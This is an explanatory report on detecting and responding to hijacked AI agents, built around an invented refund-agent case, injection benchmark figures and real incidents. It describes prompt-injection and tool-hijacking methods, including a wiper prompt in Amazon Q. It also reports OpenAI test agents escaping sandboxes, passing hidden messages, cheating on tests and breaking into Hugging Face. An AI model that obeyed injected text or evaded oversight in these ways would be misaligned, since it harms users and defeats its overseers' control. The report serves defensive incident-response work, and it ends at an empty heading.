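# Responding when hijacked AI agents affect part of a system's operations

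## What is a hijacked agent, and what changes when only part of a system is affected?

An AI agent is a language model that plans steps and acts through tools, which are outside functions such as a database lookup, a payment system or an email service. Companies use agents to answer customers, decide refunds, place orders and write software. A hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions using its own legitimate permissions. Responding to a hijack means noticing it, confirming it, finding how far it reaches, stopping it and repairing what it did. Security teams have long done this for infected computers and stolen accounts. Agents differ because the attack can arrive as ordinary text and may change only some of the agent's work while the rest carries on normally. The affected subset is the part of the system's operations that the hijack has changed.

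### How an attacker takes over an agent

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe an agentic system as one that receives a goal from a person, splits it into smaller tasks, calls tools, observes the results and repeats until it reaches the goal or a stopping point. They add the condition that people check the work far less often than the agent acts. For example, a refund agent may make hundreds of payments between a supervisor's checks.

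*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, describes the loop in more detail. The model receives standing instructions from the developer and a request from the user. It may fetch documents from a knowledge store and reason about what to do next. It then writes a tool call, a request to an outside function, such as a call to the refund tool with an order number and an amount. Other software executes the call and returns the result. The result joins the instructions in the model's context, the single stretch of text the model uses to work out its next step.

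That last step is vulnerable. A conventional program can keep commands and data in separate channels, but a language model processes its whole context as one sequence, with only textual markers between the trusted and untrusted parts. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, such as a customer who talks a sales chatbot into an unauthorised discount. In an indirect injection, the attacker's text is in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an email whose hidden text leads the agent summarising it to send out internal messages.

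*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) treats direct and indirect prompt injection as one class of attack. That is reasonable for designing defences, but the difference matters more when responding to an attack. The suspect after a direct injection is the customer in the conversation, whereas after an indirect one the culprit is whoever wrote the email or edited the web page, and the customer may be innocent.

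An agent can also be hijacked through its tools or its memory. In tool hijacking, an attacker gains control of an agent by tampering with a tool or with its description, output or credentials. For example, an altered description of a delivery-tracking tool might lead the agent to pass customers' addresses to an outsider. Poisoned memory is false or hostile content in the notes that an agent keeps between sessions, such as an entry that exempts one group of customers from returning the goods. Syed and colleagues warn that memory can carry a compromise from one session into others, so the harm may appear well after the agent read the original text.

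### An invented case: the retailer's refund agent

In this invented example, a retailer's agent decides 20,000 refund requests a day. For each one, it reads the order, the product page and the written refund policy, then issues the refund itself. On a normal day, 400 of its decisions (2%) are more generous than the policy allows, such as accepting a return a few days late or waiving a fee.

An attacker then plants hidden instructions on a product page for one product line, which brings in 200 refund requests a day. The share of these requests that get a generous refund rises from 2% to 20%, or from 4 a day to 40. Generous refunds exceed policy by $60 on average, so the 36 extra ones cost the retailer 36 × $60 = $2,160 a day. The company-wide count of generous refunds rises from 400 a day to 436.

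The agent reads the poisoned page for all 200 requests in the product line and still decides 160 of them within policy. Of the 40 generous refunds, it would have granted about 4 without the attacker's text. So neither a generous refund nor the fact that the agent read the page proves that the attacker's text changed a particular decision. The customers who received these refunds may be accomplices, or they may think the shop was kind to them.

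### Why the usual signs of intrusion may be missing

Security monitoring traditionally looks for malware, stolen passwords and odd network traffic. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the Playbook Breaks* that an attack by prompt injection or a poisoned tool can involve none of these. When an attacker manipulates a chatbot into revealing another customer's data, the network records an ordinary successful request.

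The refund agent, for example, signs in with its own valid credentials, calls a tool it has permission to call, and pays out on a real order from a real customer. An access check can establish whether the agent may issue refunds, but not whether this particular refund is deserved. The retailer has left that decision, which depends on policy and the facts, to the agent.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "event" to mean anything observable that happens on a computer system, such as an application's response to a transaction request. The definition of "incident" it uses includes an occurrence that jeopardises the integrity of information without lawful authority, or that violates security policy. A refund issued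 by a hijacked agent can be an incident and still look like a routine event in the logs.

The results of a hijacked agent's actions can look wrong even when the actions are part of its normal job. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a test that OpenAI ran on a vending-machine agent in one of its own offices. An automated attacker got the agent to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. Such an agent is meant to set prices and handle orders, but a manager who looked at the price would have seen the problem at once. This is the reason for outcome monitoring, which means watching the results of an agent's actions, such as prices, refunds and payees, for departures from a baseline (the normal rate or pattern).

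### How a hijack becomes partial

A hijack can affect only the parts of a system reached by whatever carries it. Which parts are affected and where investigators should look therefore depend on the carrier.

| What carries the hijack | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| A content source | Hidden text on one product page | Every run in which any agent read that page |
| A tool | An altered description of a delivery-tracking tool | Every agent connected to the tool, from the date of the change |
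| A customer or tenant (one client organisation on a shared platform) | A hostile document in one tenant's files | That tenant's documents, settings and accounts, then anything it shares with other tenants |
| A session | One customer manipulates the agent in a chat | The whole conversation, then other sessions from the same customer or with similar requests |
| An agent version | An older version follows an injection that a newer one ignores | Results split by version, including old versions still in use |
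| Shared memory | A false note about who qualifies for refunds | The session that wrote the note, and every session that has read it since |

The business may notice a hijack along one of these lines while it spreads along another. The retailer's sales reports are broken down by product, so the hijack shows up as strange refunds in one product line, but it spreads through a web page. Anthropic notes that a single hostile text in a public page or shared document can compromise any agent that processes it. If the retailer also has a purchasing agent that reads the page, the hijack affects more than refunds, and the refund reports won't show the rest.

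Different versions of a model can vary widely in how easily they are hijacked, which is easy to overlook. In Anthropic's coding tests, 7.03% of injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against its successor, Opus 5, in the same 40 scenarios. A company halfway through an upgrade could find that nearly all its bad decisions come from the old version. It might well mistake this for a software fault and finish the upgrade without removing the hostile text.

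Meghnagi and colleagues observe that the same malicious prompt may work in one session and fail in the next. Chance can therefore limit a hijack to some of the cases within the affected subset, as with the retailer's 40 generous refunds out of 200, and one clean test run doesn't show that an agent is safe. Meghnagi and colleagues also advise teams to ask what an attacker could have reached from a compromised session (documents, tools, other systems that trust the agent's output) as well as what the attacker did there.

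When only part of a system is affected, the decision about what to stop changes. Switching off the whole refund agent would hold up 19,800 unaffected requests a day to prevent 36 bad refunds. Switching it off only for the affected product line would be far less disruptive, but this is safe only if the team has correctly identified what is affected, and early on it has little evidence to go on.

### How often injections still succeed

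None of this would matter much if prevention worked well enough. The best models have become far harder to hijack. In an earlier benchmark that Syed and colleagues cite, attacks on a GPT-4 agent succeeded about a quarter of the time. The 2026 figures are lower but vary widely between models.

The widest recent comparison comes from the July 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic used a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK and US government AI institutes and several developers. It contains 1,130 indirect injections that were selected because they worked across many models and are designed to cause harm that is hard to reverse, including unintended payments. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, the success rate was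 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 it ranged from 20.0% for the Sol variant to 43.9% for Luna. These results are not fully comparable because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some.

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 15 would succeed in about 38% of cases (1 − 0.969¹⁵), but the measured figure is 20%. The most likely explanation is that successes cluster in situations that are especially vulnerable. If so, an average success rate is a poor guide to any one deployment. In the invented case, the hidden text changes 36 of 200 decisions, or 18%, which is far above the average single-attempt rate for any model just mentioned. But an attacker can try many texts and keep the one that works.

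OpenAI has since reported a similar improvement. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, shows resistance to indirect injection rising from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about 0.2% of attacks still succeeded. In August, TechRepublic gave the matching failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol as 3.77%, compared with about 0.05% for direct injections, so attacks that arrived in content were far more dangerous. These are OpenAI's own tests, and GPT-Red, the automated attacker used in them, also helped train the models, so other attacks might succeed more often.

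The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes a hopeful view, based on tests in 129 browser environments. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of them with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, which screen incoming content and block dangerous tool calls. Without those safeguards, and with the model's extended reasoning on, attacks succeeded at least once in 11 of the 129. A retailer that builds its own refund agent on the model does not automatically get the safeguards. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, accepts that specific cases are getting much better but holds that prevention in the general case is impossible. The test results fit his view better. Anthropic itself still called a 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk when an earlier model reached that rate in its browser tests.

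Defences outside the model help but involve trade-offs. Wang and colleagues tested eight and found none that combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Many defences do well on benchmarks because they block the content the agent reads, but a refund agent has to read orders and product pages to do its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose restricting what an agent can do once it has read untrusted text. In one of their designs, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, so hidden text cannot add a new action. The text can still change the details of an action already on the list, such as the amount of a refund.

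### The response cycle

NIST SP 800-61 revision 3, by Nelson and colleagues, organises incident response under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, in which the organisation sets policy, works out its current risks and puts safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself, in which the organisation finds and analyses possible attacks, acts against them, and restores what they damaged. The 2012 version showed incident response as a cycle, with lessons at the end. Under revision 3, organisations feed back lessons from every function as soon as they learn them, because recovery now often takes weeks or months. For the retailer, setting a refund limit belongs to Protect, noticing the generous refunds to Detect, blocking the poisoned page to Respond, and correcting payments and restarting the agent to Recover.

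NIST's guidance leaves out most technical procedures on the ground that they change too quickly for a fixed document. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, supplies some for AI systems. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (27 October 2025) goes through the NIST functions and adds AI-specific tasks to each, such as an inventory of models and prompts under Identify and the revocation of leaked keys under Respond. It also contains tables of what to log, how to contain an attack and who does what. Its list of incident types includes direct and indirect prompt injection, but in both examples the harm is an assistant disclosing restricted information. Its short description of Recover is mostly about rebuilding and retesting models. The retailer's model may not need rebuilding, because the damage is in a web page and in refunds that customers have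 already received.

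## What happened in real incidents, and how did the response go?

Several companies have published accounts of attacks on AI agents or on the software around them. In the Salesloft Drift case of August 2025, attackers stole the credentials that connected a chatbot to other systems. In the Amazon Q case a month earlier, someone tampered with the supply chain by altering a coding assistant before it reached its users. The Cline case of February 2026 began with a prompt injection flaw and ended with a tampered release. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, differed because the agents that broke in belonged to OpenAI and no outsider had hijacked them. In all four cases, people outside the company supplied facts that its own staff had missed or had not acted on.

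### Salesloft Drift: stolen tool credentials

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to customers' other software with OAuth tokens, which let one application into another without a password. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. From 8 August until at least 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records.

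The attackers didn't have to deceive the chatbot, so a record of its conversations would have shown nothing wrong. Switching it off would not have stopped the theft, because the tokens worked without it. Google's security researchers investigated and found no flaw in Salesforce's platform. According to a notice from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, the attackers were after passwords and cloud access keys, among other things, that could open further systems. They deleted their queries afterwards, which makes it harder to work out what they took.

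Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a security issue in Drift. According to the security vendor Field Effect, Salesloft had confirmed the breach a day earlier. The attackers had begun copying data 11 or 12 days before, and had held the tokens for at least seven weeks. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens that linked their products, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store.

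That closed the main route, but the warning to customers was incomplete. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which invalidates old tokens, but didn't tell them that attackers had already stolen some. Customers could reasonably think that reconnecting was enough. If they had known about the theft, they would also have searched their Salesforce records for passwords and keys and replaced any they found. Google warned the public on 26 August, six days after Salesloft's request.

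Responders also underestimated how much was affected, at first believing that the theft involved only Drift's connections to Salesforce. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that Google's researchers then found the attackers had also targeted tokens for Drift's other connections. The security firm Wiz dates the first known access to customers' mailboxes to 9 August, the second day of the theft, but Google didn't confirm it until 28 August. According to ADGM's timeline, all Drift-related tokens were cancelled on 20 August, while Field Effect mentions only those for Salesforce. Field Effect is more likely to be right, because Google later had to cancel the email tokens itself.

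CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that up to 700 customers were affected. The harm to each depended on what its stolen records contained and how quickly it replaced any credentials in them.

### Amazon Q: supply-chain tampering

Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is available as an extension for the code editor VS Code. In July 2025 an attacker obtained an access token and used it to add malicious code to the extension's public repository. AWS (2025) acknowledges that its release process then included this code automatically. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the attacker's submission to 13 July and the release, version 1.84.0, to 17 July, which means nobody stopped the code in the four days between.

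The malicious code contained a prompt that told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) lists storage, servers and user accounts among the targets. The prompt arrived inside the assistant's own software, so a filter that screens web pages and emails for hostile text would not have caught it.

The attack failed because of a syntax error in the attacker's code. AWS concluded that the error had prevented any change to customers' systems. The extension had more than 964,000 installations, but that figure covers every version since its launch, so it is better read as an upper limit on the number of people exposed.

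Accounts differ on when the problem was detected. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* reports that outside researchers flagged it on 23 July, six days after the release, and that AWS published a clean version the next day. BeyondMachines also says AWS first acknowledged the incident on 23 July, and adds that the attacker had contacted the news site 404 Media to expose weak security at Amazon. AWSInsider, however, dates the AWS bulletin to 19 July. If that is correct, AWS knew within two days of the release but took another five to publish a clean version. The later date has more support. On either account, users could get the tampered version for about a week.

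AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. These steps were sensible, but customers were unharmed because the attacker's code didn't work. If it had worked, deletions could have gone on for a week before AWS responded.

### Cline: prompt injection, then supply-chain tampering

Cline makes an AI coding assistant. In December 2025 it added a separate agent, built on Claude, to sort the problem reports that anyone can file in its public code repository. This agent could run commands, so a stranger could put instructions in a report's title and the agent might carry them out.

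*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, explains why limiting the agent's permissions did not contain the danger. The agent couldn't change Cline's code, but it shared a cache (a store of reusable files) with the nightly process that publishes new releases. An attacker who controlled the agent could leave altered files in the cache and wait for the nightly process to load them. That process had access to the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

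The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing for 39 days, until Khan made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the triage agent within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials. These included a token for publishing to npm, the public registry from which people install the command-line version of Cline, but staff deleted the wrong token. When they checked npm's management page, it showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

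Eight days later, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate but unrelated open source program. According to the advisory in OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities, Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security firm StepSecurity put downloads at about 4,000 and that Microsoft observed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

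Rizwan does not say who first noticed the release. He credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly builds, but he describes the injection route as something an attacker could do and does not trace the actual theft of the token. Someone therefore probably hijacked the triage agent to get the token, but this is not fully documented.

The incident did little damage because the extra program was harmless. Cline checked every release it had published through four distribution channels between 21 December and 17 February, and found no other unauthorised version. For npm, it compared the packages file by file with the source code. A retailer can't check refunds this way because there is no original copy of a correct refund to compare against, so someone has to judge each case against the policy.

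Cline now requires staff to test a cancelled credential directly instead of relying on a management page. It has also stopped using long-lived tokens for npm, so that mistake should not recur. Cline separately failed to answer a report for 39 days, and when Rizwan wrote, it was still setting up a formal process with deadlines for answering such reports.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face: agents that no outsider hijacked

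In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet, but they could download software packages through a shared internal service called Artifactory. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left one another messages in Artifactory, exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

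The evaluation organisation METR sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and METR suggests that agents may have taken such requests as instructions. The effect resembled an indirect prompt injection, since text in a shared service drew agents away from their assigned tasks, though no outsider wrote the requests.

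OpenAI had several warnings before the breach. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board in Artifactory, as well as forbidden internet access. Both continued into June. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and identified the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

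On 4 July the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. According to OpenAI, the leaders of detection and response did not know at this point that the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had found it eight days earlier. OpenAI also concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

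OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. The first agent runs in METR's records began at around 21:00 UTC, and according to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet about three hours later, at 00:06. The repair had closed particular routes, but the agents found new ones. They also built another message board, this time by writing messages in folder names. Some of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available, and replacing Artifactory did not change what that model had learned.

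Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents had regained internet access. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the response, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud systems and gained full control of a server.

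The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace credentials its investigators had found in the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as when OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

Responders widened containment over several days. They first stopped the test runs, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. On 20 July they blocked ExploitGym altogether and cut off outbound network access for the research environment. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but staff found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. This sequence shows that a first containment step can leave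 a lot running.

Cleanup was also difficult. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that the earlier activity had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. Stray keys, notes and files are therefore a risk as well as evidence, since another agent could find and use them even after a team has stopped the hijack.

METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the account of who saw the warnings and what they did comes from OpenAI's own report. METR's staff had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Any team that uses AI to read its logs after a hijack should expect similar errors.

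### Did OpenAI first class the behaviour as misalignment?

In a case related to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI first treated its agents' behaviour as misalignment, which means an AI system acting against its builders' intentions, rather than as a security incident. Some commentary on OpenAI's agents describes the company's response this way, but that description is not true of the breach itself.

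The related case concerned a German-language coding wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI's agents, going back to mid-May. The agents used the site to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests (Fortune, 2026). In the statement Engadget reprints, OpenAI says it considered this misalignment similar to cases it had already published and had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question. For the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI says it followed its usual security response and told the public the next day.

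A commentary in Global Security Mag argues that the classification is why the wiki case became public only when outside researchers published their findings. That may be part of the reason, but Reuters also reported, according to Engadget, that OpenAI had known for weeks and kept quiet while it faced criticism over Hugging Face. Fortune points out that OpenAI did not say in its statement what it had known or when.

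The classification affects who takes charge. A research team would want to know why the model behaved as it did, while an incident team would ask who was harmed and what to switch off. The retailer in the invented case could make the same mistake if it left the people who tune the model to deal with the generous refunds. OpenAI is now writing rules for when staff must escalate misaligned behaviour and who can pause the affected work.

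### Demonstrations on payment and shopping agents

Researchers have also shown, in tests rather than real incidents, how an attacker could reach agents more like the retailer's.

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a €0.02 transfer with hidden instructions in its description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then deliver a convincing phishing message. Such an attack would affect only the customers to whom the attacker had sent money, and the first sign might be a run of tiny transfers.

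In July 2026 Rein Security reported a chain of weaknesses in a large retailer's shopping assistant. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) reports the firm's claim that an attacker could use them to bypass security controls. In another test, Salt Labs sent the AI agent Manus an email with disguised code. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus warned its owner only after the code had run. A warning that late helps with the investigation but cannot prevent the first harmful action. The flaw has since been fixed.

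There are many such demonstrations. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four within ten days, against targets ranging from a browser agent to an agent's memory. Security firms often publish this research to promote their own products, and a successful test doesn't show how often criminals try the same thing. But *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to attack agents in this way.

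### What the disclosed cases leave out

All four incidents affected people or systems outside the company responsible. The Drift theft involved hundreds of customers, Amazon and Cline distributed tampered software to the public, and Hugging Face discovered its own break-in. Outsiders had a reason to investigate and evidence to examine. By contrast, the only sign of the retailer's hijack is a small rise in generous refunds, and the customers who receive them have no reason to complain. A hijack like this could easily go unnoticed, and a company that found it might never announce it.

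A handful of disclosed cases can't show how common hijacks are, which kind is most frequent or how long a typical one lasts. Detection times are known only for incidents that someone detected, so they probably make detection look faster than it is. Most of what is known about the responses comes from the companies involved, which have an interest in how those responses look.

The recorded delays still give a rough idea of what a slow response could cost the retailer. At $2,160 a day in extra refunds, taking 12 days to notice the hijack, about as long as Salesloft took after the copying began, would cost $25,920. Leaving a warning unanswered for 39 days, as Cline did, would cost $84,240.

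| | Salesloft Drift | Amazon Q | Cline | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Stolen tool credentials | Supply-chain tampering that carried a prompt injection | Prompt injection flaw, then supply-chain tampering | No outside hijacker |
| Route in | Salesloft's development platform | Public code repository | Titles of problem reports, then a shared cache (probable) | Flaws in a shared internal service |
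| Affected subset | Up to 700 customers | Users of version 1.84.0 | About 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0 | Parts of both companies' systems and some third-party accounts |
| First signal | Salesloft detected a security issue | Probably outside researchers or the attacker's contact with the press | Khan's report of the flaw; no name given for who noticed the release | An internal team saw forbidden internet access in May |
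| Time to detection | 11–12 days after copying began | 2 or 6 days after release, depending on the account | Less than 8 hours after release | 11.5 days from renewed internet access to the July alert |
| Time from detection to containment | Up to a day for Salesforce tokens, over a week for email tokens | 1 or 5 days, depending on the account | Unknown; corrected version about 8 hours after the bad release | First runs stopped after 5.5 hours; last model version after 10 days |
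| What responders switched off | Drift's tokens and its app-store listing | The credentials and the tampered code | The triage agent, then the bad release and the surviving token | The tests, Artifactory, network access and the model family |
| What the response missed | Email tokens, and a clear warning of theft | The malicious change in the four days before release | The original report, and the right token to cancel | Warnings in May, June and early July |
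| Cost | Stolen customer data and credentials | No known damage to customers | An unwanted but harmless program | Stolen data and credentials, and rebuilt systems |

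## How can a hijack be noticed from the agent's results?

A hijacked refund agent pays out through the normal channels, so the retailer has to look for refunds that are too generous. It needs a way to tell generous refunds from normal ones, and a way to tell whether generous refunds occur more often than they would by chance. When the second test is applied to a single product line, it can clearly reveal a hijack that barely changes the company's totals.

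### What makes a transaction unusually favourable

A transaction is unusually favourable when the other party gets clearly more than they would under the company's policy, at the market price, or in comparable past cases. For refunds, policy is usually the best standard because a program can check most of it, including what the customer paid, when the return began and whether the goods came back. A company rarely has a policy on what a box of printer paper should cost, so a purchasing agent's managers would compare its orders with market quotes. Past cases help when policy leaves the amount to judgement, as with a goodwill payment after a late delivery.

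The measurement should come from records that the agent doesn't write. If the refund agent enters its own reason for each payment, hidden text that makes it overpay can also make it enter a plausible reason. The retailer is safer comparing refunds with records from its order system, warehouse and bank.

An agent's apparent success can differ widely from the facts. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) simulated second-hand markets in which 100 agents traded for 30 days. The platform recorded a deal as complete once buyer and seller had both confirmed it, while separate records showed who owned each item and what condition it was in. For a further week, 20 of the agents worked under either ordinary instructions or instructions to exploit other traders. The researchers measured the share of these agents' agreed sales that both sides confirmed even though the seller lacked the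 item or had overstated its condition. This share rose from 15.4% under ordinary instructions to 33.4% under the exploitative ones, and to 55.5% when GPT-5.4 ran the agents.

The platform's log listed all of these as completed sales. The bad instructions came from the agents' users, not from an injection, but a hijacked seller could leave the same record. The 15.4% means that agents make many bad deals even when nobody is attacking them, so a baseline of zero would be unrealistic.

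### Which signals to watch

| Signal | What to compare | What the retailer might find | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the discount or refund | The amount against policy, the price paid or the usual amount | Refunds that average $60 more than policy allows | A faulty batch of goods |
| Repeated payees | Refunds per customer, card or delivery address | One card that receives refunds on many orders | A business customer with many orders |
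| New counterparties | The share of money going to recently created accounts | First orders followed at once by refunds | A campaign to win new customers |
| Clustering by content source | Generous decisions, split by the page or document the agent read | 20% generous for one page and 2% elsewhere | A page with the wrong return terms |
| Reconciliation mismatches | The agent's records against the warehouse, bank or supplier | A refund for a return that never arrived | A late parcel |

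These signals help detect different attacks. Checking payment size can catch a single huge payment. For example, The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that a chatbot transferred $47,000 after one prompt in a hacking competition. Checking for repeated payees is useful when the attacker collects the money. It might miss the retailer's hijack, because the 36 extra refunds a day may go to 36 ordinary customers.

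Clustering by content source would point most directly to the poisoned page, but only if the retailer logs which page the agent read for each decision. Reconciliation works even when the agent's own records are false, but it is slower because a parcel can take a week to reach the warehouse, and the retailer can't call it missing before then.

None of these signals identifies the cause. A cluster of undeserved refunds could come from people lying to an agent that is working as designed. People were cheating retailers out of refunds long before agents handled them, and some do it as a business. *Having Your Cake and Eating It*, a study of criminal forums, found 2,251 providers of such scams, which targeted 264 merchants. One provider helped customers obtain at least $81,159 in refunds over three months.

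### Why the company's total hides the hijack

The number of generous refunds varies from day to day even when nothing is wrong. If decisions are independent and the underlying rate is steady, the daily count roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of uncommon events in a fixed period. Its standard deviation, which measures day-to-day variation, is the square root of the average daily count.

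The retailer averages 400 generous refunds a day, so the standard deviation is √400 = 20. The hijack adds 36, which raises the total to 436, or 1.8 standard deviations above normal. A day that high would happen by chance about once a month, so a manager would have little reason to investigate. But all 36 refunds are in one product line, which averages 4 a day with a standard deviation of √4 = 2. They raise that line's total to 40, which is 18 standard deviations above normal and would practically never happen by chance.

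The relationship between the two figures is general. Suppose the company handles N requests a day, a share p of them normally end in a generous refund, and the affected subset receives a share f of all requests. If the hijack adds x generous refunds a day, then:

- signal in the subset = x / √(f × N × p)
- signal in the total = x / √(N × p)

Dividing the second by the first gives √f. So when the baseline rates are equal, the overall signal is the subset's signal times the square root of the subset's share of traffic. The affected line has 1% of requests, so its signal of 18 standard deviations shrinks to 18 × √0.01 = 1.8 in the total. A hijack confined to this line would need to add 60 generous refunds a day to reach three standard deviations in the total, overpaying on nearly a third of the line's requests.

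The choice of subset matters as much as the decision to look at subsets at all:

| View of the data | Normal count per day | Count with the hijack | Standard deviation | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 400 | 436 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Department of ten lines, including the affected one | 40 | 76 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Affected product line | 4 | 40 | 2 | 18 |
| One of ten equal sales regions | 40 | 43.6 | 6.3 | 0.6 |

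Splitting the data by region makes the hijack harder to see than in the total, because customers in every region buy the affected product. The retailer should instead split the data by what could have carried the hijack, such as pages and tools.

Real data vary more than a Poisson model predicts, since demand changes with weekends, holidays and the weather. This extra variation hides a hijack more in the company-wide total than in the affected line's count. If a holiday raises refund requests by 10% everywhere, the company's count goes up by 40, more than the hijack adds, but the affected line's normal count goes up by only 0.4. Tracking the share of requests that end in a generous refund removes much of the effect of changing demand. The retailer should still set its limits from the variation in its own past data.

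### What it costs to watch many subsets

Every extra chart adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the retailer has 100 equal product lines, each averaging 4 generous refunds a day, and will accept one false alarm per 100 days across all of them. Each line may then produce a false alarm on only 1 day in 10,000. Under the Poisson model, a line has a 0.027% chance of reaching 13 generous refunds on a normal day and a 0.008% chance of reaching 14. The limit must therefore be 14, which gives about one false alarm every 130 days across all the lines.

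The hijacked line produces 40 generous refunds a day, so it reaches 14 in about 8.4 hours if requests arrive evenly. By then the hijack has cost roughly $750. An alarm on the company's total with the same tolerance for false alarms would need a limit of about 448. The total stays below that on a typical hijacked day, so the alarm would take more than three days on average to go off. By then the extra refunds would have cost over $7,000.

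Watching many lines requires only a slightly higher limit. If the retailer watched only this line, it could set the limit at 10 and save about two and a half hours. If it watched 1,000 subsets of the same size, the limit would rise only to 16. Under the Poisson model, the probability of a count falls very quickly as the count grows, so a small rise in the limit offsets the extra false alarms from many more charts.

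The way the retailer counts can delay the alarm more than the limit does. If the count restarts at midnight, a hijack that begins at 8 p.m. produces only six or seven generous refunds before the reset, and the alarm goes off after 8 the next morning. A report that someone reads once a day would add further delay. A running count of the past 24 hours avoids the reset, but it needs a slightly higher limit because it has more opportunities to exceed the limit by chance.

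### Catching a slow change

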